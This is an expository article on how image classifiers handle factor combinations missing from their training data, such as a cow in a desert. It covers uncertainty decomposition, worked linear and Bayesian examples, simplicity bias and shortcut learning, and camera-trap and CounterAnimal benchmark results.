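# Classifiers and unseen combinations: epistemic uncertainty where the training data has gaps

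## Missing combinations and the uncertainty they leave

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers usually build one by collecting inputs that people have already labelled and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The classifier works well as long as later inputs resemble the training inputs, but it is less reliable when an input combines familiar things in a way that no training example did.

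Take a collection of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands in a desert:

| | Grass | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | present | missing |
| **Camel** | missing | present |

This collection has two *factors*, animal and background. A factor is a property of an input that takes one of several values, and a *combination* fixes one value for each factor, such as cow and desert. The *support* of the training data is the set of combinations (or, at a finer level, individual inputs) with a non-zero probability of appearing in it. Here the support contains two of the four possible combinations. Each animal appears with only one background and each background with only one animal, so the two factors are *fully confounded*.

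When each of two animals appears against only one of two backgrounds in the training photographs, a rule that uses only the animal and a rule that uses only the background both label every photograph correctly. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call such a collection a diagonal dataset because the filled cells lie on the diagonal of the table of combinations. They point out that no single model can follow both rules once the other cells are included. A classifier that follows the background perfectly gets everything right on the diagonal, but scores 50 percent when tested on equal numbers from all four cells with the animal as the correct answer.

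A rule gives one of two labels to each of four combinations, so there are sixteen possible rules. The training photographs fix two of the labels, which leaves four rules: the animal rule, the background rule, one that outputs "camel" only for a camel in a desert, and one that outputs "cow" only for a cow on grass. For a cow in a desert, two of these rules give "cow" and two give "camel". The same problem arises beyond photographs. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, notes that predictors which agree on the whole training support may still disagree on new combinations.

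### Rare, missing and never seen

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, labelled photographs of cows in different places. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service gave "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or above. For another seaside photograph, it gave "mammal" but not "cow". The paper used these pictures only to illustrate the problem, and measured it in experiments on wild animals at camera sites absent from training.

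*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network fails on cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

The word "mostly" means that the odd combination is rare but has a small positive probability. Some training photographs show it, and an engineer can give those photographs extra weight. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a subtler method that compares several sources of data. If cows stand on green backgrounds 80 percent of the time in one country and 90 percent in another, the link between cow and green varies, and a training method can learn to discard links that vary. But if both figures are 100 percent, and the same is true of camels and deserts, the background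 predicts the label as consistently as the animal does, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

That is a *missing* combination, one absent from training although each of its values appears there in other combinations. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines it with two sets. The first is the support of the training data. The second contains every combination that can be assembled from values seen in training, here all four cells of the table. The missing combinations are those in the second set but not the first. Mahajan and colleagues also assume that photographs of a given combination follow the same distribution in training and in use, so that only the frequencies of the combinations change. Without this assumption, a classifier might fail on a cow in a desert merely because someone had changed the camera.

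A cow on snow is a different problem if no training photograph shows snow. The factor value itself is then new, and even a model that perfectly separates animals from backgrounds has had no examples of snow. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer et al., 2023) excludes such cases from its definition of compositional generalisation, which requires every component of a test input to have occurred in training.

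Whether a photograph combines familiar values or contains a new one depends partly on how the factors are defined. If "background" has the values green and beige, a cow on a beach pairs a familiar animal with a familiar background. But if beach is a separate value and the training data contained no beaches, the background is new. An outsider also cannot tell from ClarifAI's output alone whether cows on beaches were rare in its training data or absent from it.

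### Two kinds of uncertainty

A careful classifier would be uncertain about the cow in the desert, and the reason for its uncertainty would matter. The usual account distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, about an outcome that remains open even to someone who knows the right predictor, from *epistemic* uncertainty, about which predictor is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions. Will a tossed coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds on both, but a dictionary can resolve only the second.

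To estimate the epistemic part, practitioners often train an *ensemble*: several models on the same task, typically identical in design but started from different random settings. Where the data pin down the answer, the members should agree. Where the data leave it open, one hopes that they will differ. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of such methods, describe the standard way of turning the members' predictions into numbers. It uses entropy, which for a model that gives "cow" the probability *p* is

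H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is one half and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The decomposition then has these parts:

- *total uncertainty* is the entropy of the members' average prediction;
- *aleatoric uncertainty* is the average of the members' own entropies;
- *epistemic uncertainty* is total minus aleatoric.

The difference is a mutual information, which measures how much we would expect to learn about the label if we were told which member to believe. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

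Show a cow in a desert to an ensemble of two models, and consider three pairs of outputs.

| "Cow" probability, model A | "Cow" probability, model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If two models output 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model alone is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits count as epistemic uncertainty. This is the desired result, because it reflects the disagreement between a model that has picked up the animal and one that has picked up the background.

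When both models output 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it now counts as aleatoric, as if the photograph's label were a coin toss. When both output 0.01, the total falls almost to zero, even though both models are confidently wrong.

### What the data justify and what a model reports

The same training photographs could have produced all three ensembles, so the epistemic figures in the table (0.92, 0 and 0) reflect how two particular models turned out in training. They cannot all be correct measures of the uncertainty the photographs leave.

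If the animal rule and the background rule are equally likely, the photographs justify exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the cow in the desert. All of it is epistemic, because each rule gives a definite label and the two labels differ. A person who knows what a cow is, and is 90 percent sure that the labels follow the animal, has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty. That confidence comes from knowledge outside the photographs, which a network trained on them alone lacks.

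A model's reported uncertainty can fall short of this in at least two ways, which correspond to the two rows of the table with zero epistemic uncertainty. First, the members of an ensemble may all learn the same shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on diagonal datasets of simple drawn shapes, where colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well. Colour was by far the most preferred cue in all three, and the order of preference was consistent over ten random starts. Ensemble members differ because of their random starts, so they may differ very little here.

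The members of an ensemble may instead all hedge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, illustrates this with a small problem. An input is either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0, where labels are fair coin flips. For the input 1, a hidden bit decides the label, and the training data carries no information about that bit. In a noisy version, the label matches the hidden bit nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the input 1. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this version. Their disagreement was about 0.33 bits early in training and fell to about 0.0005 by the end, although the true epistemic uncertainty had not changed. Training rewards the best hedged prediction, so all eight networks converged on it, and their agreement made the epistemic uncertainty look like noise in the labels.

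Even when an ensemble's members do split between the rules, the epistemic term depends on how evenly they split. If four of five members give "cow" a probability of 0.01 and one gives it 0.99, the term is 0.65 bits, compared with 0.92 for an even split, although the photographs are no more informative. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat these quantities as estimates, which can be badly off, and warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether one can trust it. Researchers also dispute whether disagreement is the right thing to measure. For the cow in the desert, a high epistemic term is a reason to investigate, but a low one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

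### More photographs, or different ones

Collecting more data, the standard remedy for epistemic uncertainty, doesn't help with a missing combination if the new data lacks it too. The animal rule and the background rule both label a photograph of a cow on grass "cow", so the photograph doesn't change the odds between them. If the two rules start out equally likely, they stay that way after a million more cows on grass and camels in deserts, and the uncertainty about the label of a cow in a desert stays at 1 bit.

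One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert can remove the full bit of uncertainty if we assume that the labels follow a single factor, either the animal or the background. If the label is "cow", the background rule is ruled out. Without that assumption, the label settles only the empty cell that the photograph came from. Two of the four rules that fitted the original collection also fit the new label. These are the animal rule and the rule that outputs "camel" only for a camel in a desert, and they differ on a camel on grass.

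Labelling mistakes change how quickly new labels reduce the uncertainty, but labels still help only if they come from the unseen region. In the noisy version of Young's problem, ten labels from that region reduce the expected uncertainty from 0.53 bits to below 0.01, while any number of labels from the region already seen leaves it unchanged. In another of Young's examples, where the task is to predict points on a smooth curve, more data of the familiar kind slightly increased the epistemic uncertainty.

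Rare combinations, unlike those that never occur in the data source, are likely to appear once the collection is large enough. If one photograph in a thousand shows a cow in a desert, a random collection of a thousand has a 37 percent chance of containing none, while for ten thousand the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Young proves a similar result for uncertainty, showing that a sample of *n* examples does essentially nothing to reduce it until the rare kind makes up at least about one part in *n*. A rare combination can therefore be effectively missing from a small collection. Collecting more data from the same source fixes this only if the combination has a nonzero probability of appearing there.

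Missing combinations are hard to classify under the usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty. Young quotes a much-cited definition by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, likewise call it reducible in the sense that a model with unlimited data recovers the true probabilities. If "data" means further draws from the same source, the uncertainty about the cow in the desert does not fit the definition, and some researchers conclude that it should count as irreducible. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) take this view in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They study when data from some populations, together with assumptions about cause and effect, determine how well a classifier will do in a new one. When the data and assumptions are not enough, they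 call the remaining uncertainty a type of aleatoric uncertainty, since a larger sample from the old populations cannot explain it away. In one of their constructed examples, a classifier errs on 1 and 4 percent of cases in the two populations it learned from and on 49 percent in the new one. They compute a worst-case bound on the error instead of a single estimate.

By contrast, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classifies uncertainty outside the training support as epistemic, because it concerns whether the model is working where its training data are informative. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the word "reducible", which has no definite meaning until one specifies how the new data will be gathered. Young reaches the same conclusion and therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only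 data from a different source would remove.

Young's division seems better. Those who call the uncertainty irreducible are right that enlarging the old collection won't help. But one photograph of a cow in a desert can tell us its label, whereas a fair coin stays unpredictable after any number of tosses. Calling both irreducible obscures the one available remedy, which is to collect examples of the missing combination. The distinction matters in practice because many active-learning systems, which choose the next examples for people to label, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more samples from the usual source. Young points out that, for a missing combination, this spends the labelling budget on examples that don't help.

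## Cows on grass and camels on sand, solved by hand

The cow-and-camel problem has an exact solution if we reduce each photograph to two numbers. Let *s* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *t* be +1 for grass and −1 for desert. The correct label is *s*, whatever the background. The classifier receives the pair (*a·s*, *b·t*), where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that set the strength of the animal and background cues. For example, a photograph of a distant cow in a wide meadow has a small *a* and a large *b*.

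The classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results:

score = *w*₁·*a·s* + *w*₂·*b·t*.

A positive score means "cow", and training asks for +1 on cows and −1 on camels. This is an *additive model*: its score is a sum of one contribution per factor, with no term for particular combinations. Write *u* = *a·w*₁ for the size of the animal's contribution and *v* = *b·w*₂ for the background's. The four scores are then:

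| | Grass | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | *u* + *v* | *u* − *v* |
| **Camel** | −*u* + *v* | −*u* − *v* |

Fitting the photographs of cows on grass requires *u* + *v* = 1. Fitting those of camels in the desert requires −*u* − *v* = −1, which is the same equation. The two kinds of photograph therefore give only one equation for two unknowns, and the score for a cow in a desert, *u* − *v*, can be any number. Both the animal rule (*u* = 1, *v* = 0) and the background rule (*u* = 0, *v* = 1) satisfy the equation.

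### The fit with the smallest weights

Common training methods break the tie by settling on the smallest weights that fit, meaning those that minimise *w*₁² + *w*₂². In terms of the contributions, they minimise *u*²/*a*² + *v*²/*b*² subject to *u* + *v* = 1. Substituting *v* = 1 − *u* and setting the derivative to zero gives *u*/*a*² = *v*/*b*², so the two cues share the score in proportion to the squares of their strengths:

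*u* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), *v* = *b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

The score for a cow in a desert is the difference,

(*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²).

This is zero, a tie, when the two cues are equally strong. Otherwise the stronger cue decides the answer, and squaring increases its advantage. An animal cue with 0.3 times the strength of the background cue contributes only 8 percent of the total. A weak cue needs a larger weight to contribute as much as a strong one. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, the animal rule needs a weight of 10, which adds 100 to the quantity that training minimises, while the background rule adds 1.

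### What an ideal Bayesian would conclude

Picking a single pair of weights may be the problem. A Bayesian calculation keeps every pair that fits the data and weighs the pairs by a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each pair was before the data arrived. Here we assume that each weight has an independent standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1) and that the training labels contain no noise. Under this prior, *u* has variance *a*² and *v* has variance *b*². The photographs fix *u* + *v* at exactly 1, so we need the distribution of *u* − *v* given *u* + *v* = 1.

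The sum and the difference both have variance *a*² + *b*², and their covariance is *a*² − *b*². The standard formulas for conditioning one normal variable on another give

mean = (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²),

variance = (*a*² + *b*²) − (*a*² − *b*²)²/(*a*² + *b*²) = 4*a*²*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

The mean is the smallest-weights answer again. On the two combinations seen in training the score is ±(*u* + *v*), which the data have fixed at ±1, so the variance there is zero. The model thus has no doubt where it has data and some doubt where it has none, as one would want. How much doubt depends on the strengths. With *b* = 1, a cow in a desert gives:

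| Strength of animal cue, *a* | Mean score | Standard deviation | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.83 | 0.57 | about 7% |
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.20 | less than one in a million |

The epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit in the first row, 0.38 bits in the second and about 0.00001 bits in the third. Yet the photographs contain no more evidence against the animal rule in the last row than in the first.

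The prior causes the error. With *a* = 0.1, the animal rule's weight of 10 is ten prior standard deviations from zero, while the background rule's weight of 1 is only one away. Treating the two weights alike in the prior therefore amounts to a strong assumption that faint cues contribute little. An ideal Bayesian who starts from this prior calculates correctly but ends up confidently wrong. If the two cues' strengths were swapped, the same calculation would leave the Bayesian confidently right, with no better justification.

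Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 leaves the mean at −0.98 but increases the spread tenfold, which raises the probability of "cow" to 31 percent. However, nothing in the data justifies choosing the wider prior. A common way to set the width is to take the value that makes the training labels most probable. Here that value is 0.995, which brings back the confident error. Rescaling both inputs to equal strength would restore the 50 percent. That is easy when the animal and the background are in separate columns, but in a photograph both are represented by pixels, and nobody knows in advance which pixels to amplify.

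### The same spread from gradient descent

Few practitioners do the Bayesian calculation for a large model. Most who want an uncertainty estimate use an ensemble. In the linear problem, we can work out exactly what the disagreement between the ensemble's members measures.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. For a linear score with squared error, each adjustment is a multiple of the training input. Both training inputs here are multiples of (*a*, *b*), so training changes the weights only along that direction. The component of the starting weights along the perpendicular direction, (*b*, −*a*), stays the same.

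If each member starts from standard normal random weights, it finishes at the smallest-weights solution plus its own leftover of random size *z*, also standard normal. The leftover adds 2*abz*/√(*a*² + *b*²) to the score for a cow in a desert and nothing to the scores for the combinations seen in training. The variance of the cow-in-a-desert score across members is therefore 4*a*²*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²), exactly the Bayesian answer, so a large ensemble reproduces the table above, including its last row.

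If every member starts from zero, there is no leftover, and all members finish with identical weights. Their disagreement is then zero even when *a* = *b* and the label is a complete toss-up. Starting weights a tenth as large give a tenth of the spread. Many practitioners also add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the leftover a little at every step. Nothing in the data restores it, so a long enough run removes the disagreement too. The disagreement over the cow in the desert therefore comes from the starting weights and may not survive training. Real networks are not linear, and how much disagreement their ensembles keep has to be measured by experiment.

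### Adding the cow in the desert

Adding photographs of cows in deserts to the training set gives a second equation, *u* − *v* = 1. Combined with *u* + *v* = 1, it gives *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. The only missing combination is the camel on grass, and its score is −*u* + *v* = −1, which is correct. This holds for any strengths *a* and *b*, however faint the animal cue, and the Bayesian variance is also zero.

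So the additive model is right, and entirely certain, about a combination it has never seen. Yet the three labels alone still allow two of the sixteen rules. The additive form, together with the demand for scores of exactly ±1, excludes the wrong one. A model with an added constant that only had to land on the correct side of zero could still go wrong. The score *s* + *t* + 1, for instance, gives 3, 1 and −1 on the three training combinations and +1 for the camel on grass. (With more factors and values, whether an additive model can fill a gap depends on which other combinations are present.)

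The certainty depends on the assumption that no combination is an exception, which we cannot check from the photographs. We can drop this assumption by giving the model two more features. One is a constant equal to 1. The other is the product *c·s·t*, which equals +*c* for a cow on grass or a camel in a desert and −*c* for the other two combinations. We set *a* = *b* = 1, so that *c* measures how strongly the input represents whole combinations compared with single factors.

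Call the contributions of the constant and the product *k* and *m*. The three training combinations require

*k* + *u* + *v* + *m* = 1, *k* + *u* − *v* − *m* = 1, *k* − *u* − *v* + *m* = −1,

and these leave one free number: *k* = −*m*, *v* = −*m* and *u* = 1 + *m*. The smallest weights minimise *k*² + *u*² + *v*² + *m*²/*c*², which gives *m* = −*c*²/(1 + 3*c*²). The score for a camel on grass is then

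*k* − *u* + *v* − *m* = −1 − 4*m* = (*c*² − 1)/(1 + 3*c*²).

With the same standard normal prior as before, its standard deviation is 4*c*/√(1 + 3*c*²).

| Strength of the product feature, *c* | Score for a camel on grass | Standard deviation | Probability of "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.96 | 0.39 | 99% |
| 0.5 | −0.43 | 1.51 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 50% |

In the middle row, the animal contributes six sevenths, the constant and the background one seventh each, and the product minus one seventh. These add up to exactly ±1 on the training combinations, but only to −3/7 on the camel on grass, where the correct answer is −1. The animal alone would have fitted all the training data, but the fit favors a small sum of squared weights, and spreading the weight over several features makes that sum smaller. At *c* = 1 the model is a lookup table. For any two combinations, the products of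 their matching features sum to zero, so fitting three combinations has no effect on the output for the fourth.

### A general theory of combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld's *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to any number of factors and values. It studies *kernel models*, which turn each input into a fixed list of features and train only the weights on that list. The features affect a kernel model's predictions only through the similarity between inputs, which is calculated by multiplying their matching features and adding the products. The linear and four-feature models above are examples, and very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models under certain conditions.

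The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on which factor values they share. A cow on grass is then as similar to a cow in a desert as a camel on grass is to a camel in a desert. Under this assumption, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the models are *conjunction-wise additive*. This means that the score for any input is a sum of terms, one for each of its factor values and combinations of factor values that occurred in training. With two factors, a training input gets a term for its animal, one for its background and one for the pair. The model can memorise any training labels, but a missing combination has no pair term, so its score is just the sum of the animal and background terms.

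An additive model therefore fails on some tasks. Suppose the label is +1 when the animal is in its usual place (a cow on grass or a camel in a desert) and −1 otherwise. An additive model with a constant, fitted to every combination except the camel on grass, gives that combination a score of 3 instead of −1. Lippl and Stachenfeld make the same point with a task in which a model must decide whether two items belong to the same class. Kernel models learn the training pairs but cannot extend the relation to new pairs.

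Even on tasks that addition can solve, the model may find the wrong sum. One failure is the *memorization leak*: the model credits part of each training label to the specific pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. In their cleanest example, the two factors stand for numbers from −4 to 4, the target is their sum, and training includes every pair that contains a zero. The predictions for new pairs are proportional to the correct sums but too small. If *S* is the share of the representation devoted to each single factor, with 1 − 2*S* left for the pair, the constant of proportionality is

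*pS*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *p* is the number of values that training pairs with everything. For *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1 it is two thirds, so a true sum of 6 comes out as 4. With *p* = 3 it rises to 0.86. Whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range covered in training makes no difference.

The other failure is *shortcut bias*, in which the model relies on a feature that predicts most of the training labels but fails on the missing combination. In the three-combination problem, the background alone predicts two of the three labels correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld solve nearly the same problem under the name "partial exposure" and find a score of size 2*S*²/(1 − 2*S*²) on the missing combination. In the four-feature model *S* equals (1 − *c*²)/2, so their formula gives 0.96, 0.39 and 0 for the three values of *c*. The middle figure differs from 0.43 because they assume that inputs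 with nothing in common have zero similarity. They also solve a task where the background never varies in training and so cannot be a shortcut. The score there is *S*/(1 − *S*), which is 0.6 for the *S* that gave 0.39. Memorization leak accounts for the fall from 1 to 0.6, and the shortcut accounts for the further fall to 0.39.

In practice, network depth affects *c*, or *S*. In networks with random weights, Lippl and Stachenfeld find that extra layers eventually shift the representation from single factors towards whole combinations. For the most common type of unit, the ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), they prove that an infinitely deep random network represents only whole combinations, which makes it the lookup table in the last row.

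### Tests on deep networks

The theory does not strictly apply to trained networks, because they can change their features. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested it on them anyway, using inputs made of two or three images. They trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on handwritten digits from MNIST. For two larger designs, residual networks and vision transformers, they used small photographs from CIFAR-10.

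On the addition task, the networks' predictions for new pairs rose roughly in a straight line with the true sum, but with a slope below 1, as the memorization leak implies. The slope was closer to 1 when training covered more pairs and when the two images were further apart. In the convolutional networks, greater distance between the images also went with a weaker representation of the pair as a whole. The fit was looser for the residual networks and transformers, which also did not fully learn their training data.

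To test for shortcut bias, they used a task with three factors, in which a context cue determines which of two other images decides the label. When the training set lacked only a few combinations of those two images, the networks did better than chance on the missing ones. When it lacked a quarter of them, the context cue alone predicted two thirds of the training labels, and the networks fell below chance. In most versions of this task, an additive formula still accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in the convolutional networks' outputs, so their errors fit the theory.

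The agreement is qualitative. The networks' internal similarities changed substantially during training, and the measured slopes did not match the formula's numbers. Networks that learn their own features can also go beyond addition. When Lippl and Stachenfeld started ReLU networks from very small weights, they solved the same-class task that kernel models cannot solve, by devoting the same unit to all items of a class. Convolutional networks managed this partly, and only when the two digits did not lie on top of each other. So networks tend to use addition on tasks that it can solve, but they are not strictly limited to it.

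### Simplicity bias

The cue strengths *a* and *b* are set by hand in the solved problem, but in a network that sees only pixels, a cue's effective strength depends on how easily training can extract it. Networks often behave as if the background, or some other simple cue, were by far the stronger one. Researchers call this tendency to settle on the simplest sufficient feature *simplicity bias*.

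Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one, because positive examples lie on one side and negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands. They then built fully confounded datasets, in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled one set of features among the test examples, which broke its link with the label, and left the rest unchanged.

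Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when the simple one was removed. Their confidence also didn't fall when the complex features contradicted the simple one, as the distribution of scores stayed essentially the same.

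Shah and colleagues ran an image experiment similar to the cows and camels. They stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit and did not use the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy. In a further test, the researchers made the simple feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95 percent of labels, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature, with the resulting 5 percent error. This goes beyond the fully confounded case because the data favoured the complex features.

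The linear model partly explains why the simple cue wins. When the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent increases the animal's contribution in proportion to *a*² and the background's in proportion to *b*². Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove much the same for networks with one hidden layer. Early in training, the contribution of a misleading feature grows with its squared magnitude times its correlation with the label. If that feature is also much less noisy than the correct one, it soon almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

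The correct feature may also be harder to compute than the shortcut, as an animal's shape is harder to compute than the colour of the ground. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network trained on examples whose label depends on whether two input bits differ, while a third bit agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once it uses that bit to classify most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples produce little error, which leaves little training signal for learning the other two bits. When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that when exceptions keep a fixed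 share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule, though it does not forget the shortcut.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show for linear networks that features shared by most of the training examples also carry more weight after training has finished, provided the examples vary enough within each group. They find that the shortcut can still dominate when the margin between classes is limited, so training's tendency to produce wide margins, which earlier work had blamed, cannot be the only cause.

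### Strength against reliability

These results mix two properties of a cue: how well it predicts the label and how easy it is to pick up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these properties, which they call *predictivity* and *availability*. They control availability mainly by multiplying a feature by a constant, as *a* and *b* do. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Adding layers strengthened this bias. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours were both clues to the label, networks relied more on the colour of the larger object. This suggests that backgrounds are such effective shortcuts partly because they cover most of the picture.

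Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed almost no bias towards the available feature, which seems to contradict the calculation above, where a linear model follows the stronger cue to near-certainty. The results differ because their features were noisy and only partly correlated. The features therefore disagreed in many training examples, and those examples determined the weights regardless of scaling. When the cues are fully confounded, no training example separates them, so only their relative strength determines which one the model follows.

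Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, make the condition exact for linear regression. If the training data determine the weights, a model with no penalty on weight size learns, on average, no reliance on the misleading feature. The condition depends on how much that feature still varies once the correct one is known. For two features like *s* and *t* with correlation *r*, this remaining variation is 1 − *r*², which falls to zero when they always agree. They also show that a penalty on large weights brings some reliance back even when the data determine the weights. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance still rises with the penalty, so an engineer who tunes a model on photographs like the training ones will tend to choose a value that increases it.

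More data doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the labels it gets wrong. A more complex rule shortens the total only when there are enough examples where it avoids errors to make up for its own longer description. In the networks they tested, the choice of features followed this pattern as the data grew. In the cow and camel example, the background rule makes no mistakes in training, so a more complex rule has no errors to avoid, however large the training set grows.

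Changing the training procedure has given mixed results. *Muon* is a recent training method designed to learn features more evenly than ordinary gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the two on digit images in which one pixel correlates with the label. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it prefers the dominant feature, which was then the digit. Muon overtook it as the pixel grew brighter, because that preference came to favour the pixel instead.

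Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on stacked digits and vehicles with a small four-layer network. Swapping the digits at test time while keeping the labels caused errors on nearly 100 percent of images, and training with Muon did not get networks to learn the vehicles either. Training in rounds did work. After each round, Yunis identified the few directions in the weights that mattered most and barred the next network from using them. Later networks depended on the vehicles, and swapping those caused errors on more than 70 percent of images. Their error rate on ordinary test images also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits. An engineer who ran both kinds of network would see them disagree about a zero paired with a truck.

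## Animals and vehicles in unusual places

Beery and colleagues used camera traps to measure the problem that their cow photographs illustrated. These are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, so researchers can control the backgrounds in a classifier's training data by choosing which cameras to use.

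The experiment used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as coyote and bobcat. The classifier was a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Beery and colleagues trained it further on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other sites. They also trained and tested a second version on pictures cropped to a box around the animal.

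| | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole picture** | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| **Cropped to the animal** | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping cut the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings probably caused a good part of it. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, and a crop still contains some background and the site's lighting. The two test sets had a similar mix of species overall, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the gap. But each site had its own mix, so the background was a useful clue to the species during training. By a rough extrapolation, the classifier needed 10,000 training examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

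The classifier made some of its errors with high confidence. At new sites, it labelled one bobcat "cat" in three successive frames, with an average confidence of 0.82, and labelled another bobcat "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84.

A new site is a new value of the background factor, however, so this experiment does not test missing combinations.

### Common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, came closer to testing them with CounterAnimal, a benchmark of real photographs. They collected several hundred recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, discarded the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed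 by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate into an easy group (7,174 in total) and those with the background on which it was least accurate into a hard group (5,926).

This model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8 percent against the sky to 41.8 percent in trees. Over the whole benchmark, it scored 67.1 percent on the easy group and 37.0 percent on the hard one.

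Those figures exaggerate the effect, because Wang and colleagues used the same model's errors to form the groups. Fifteen ImageNet classifiers that were not used to form the groups give a fairer estimate. They lost between 8 and 20 percentage points of accuracy, and the widely used ResNet-50 fell from 81.4 to 66.1 percent. The hard backgrounds seem less usual for the animals concerned, but the groups were chosen by accuracy, and nobody established how common each pairing, such as a polar bear on grass, was in the training data.

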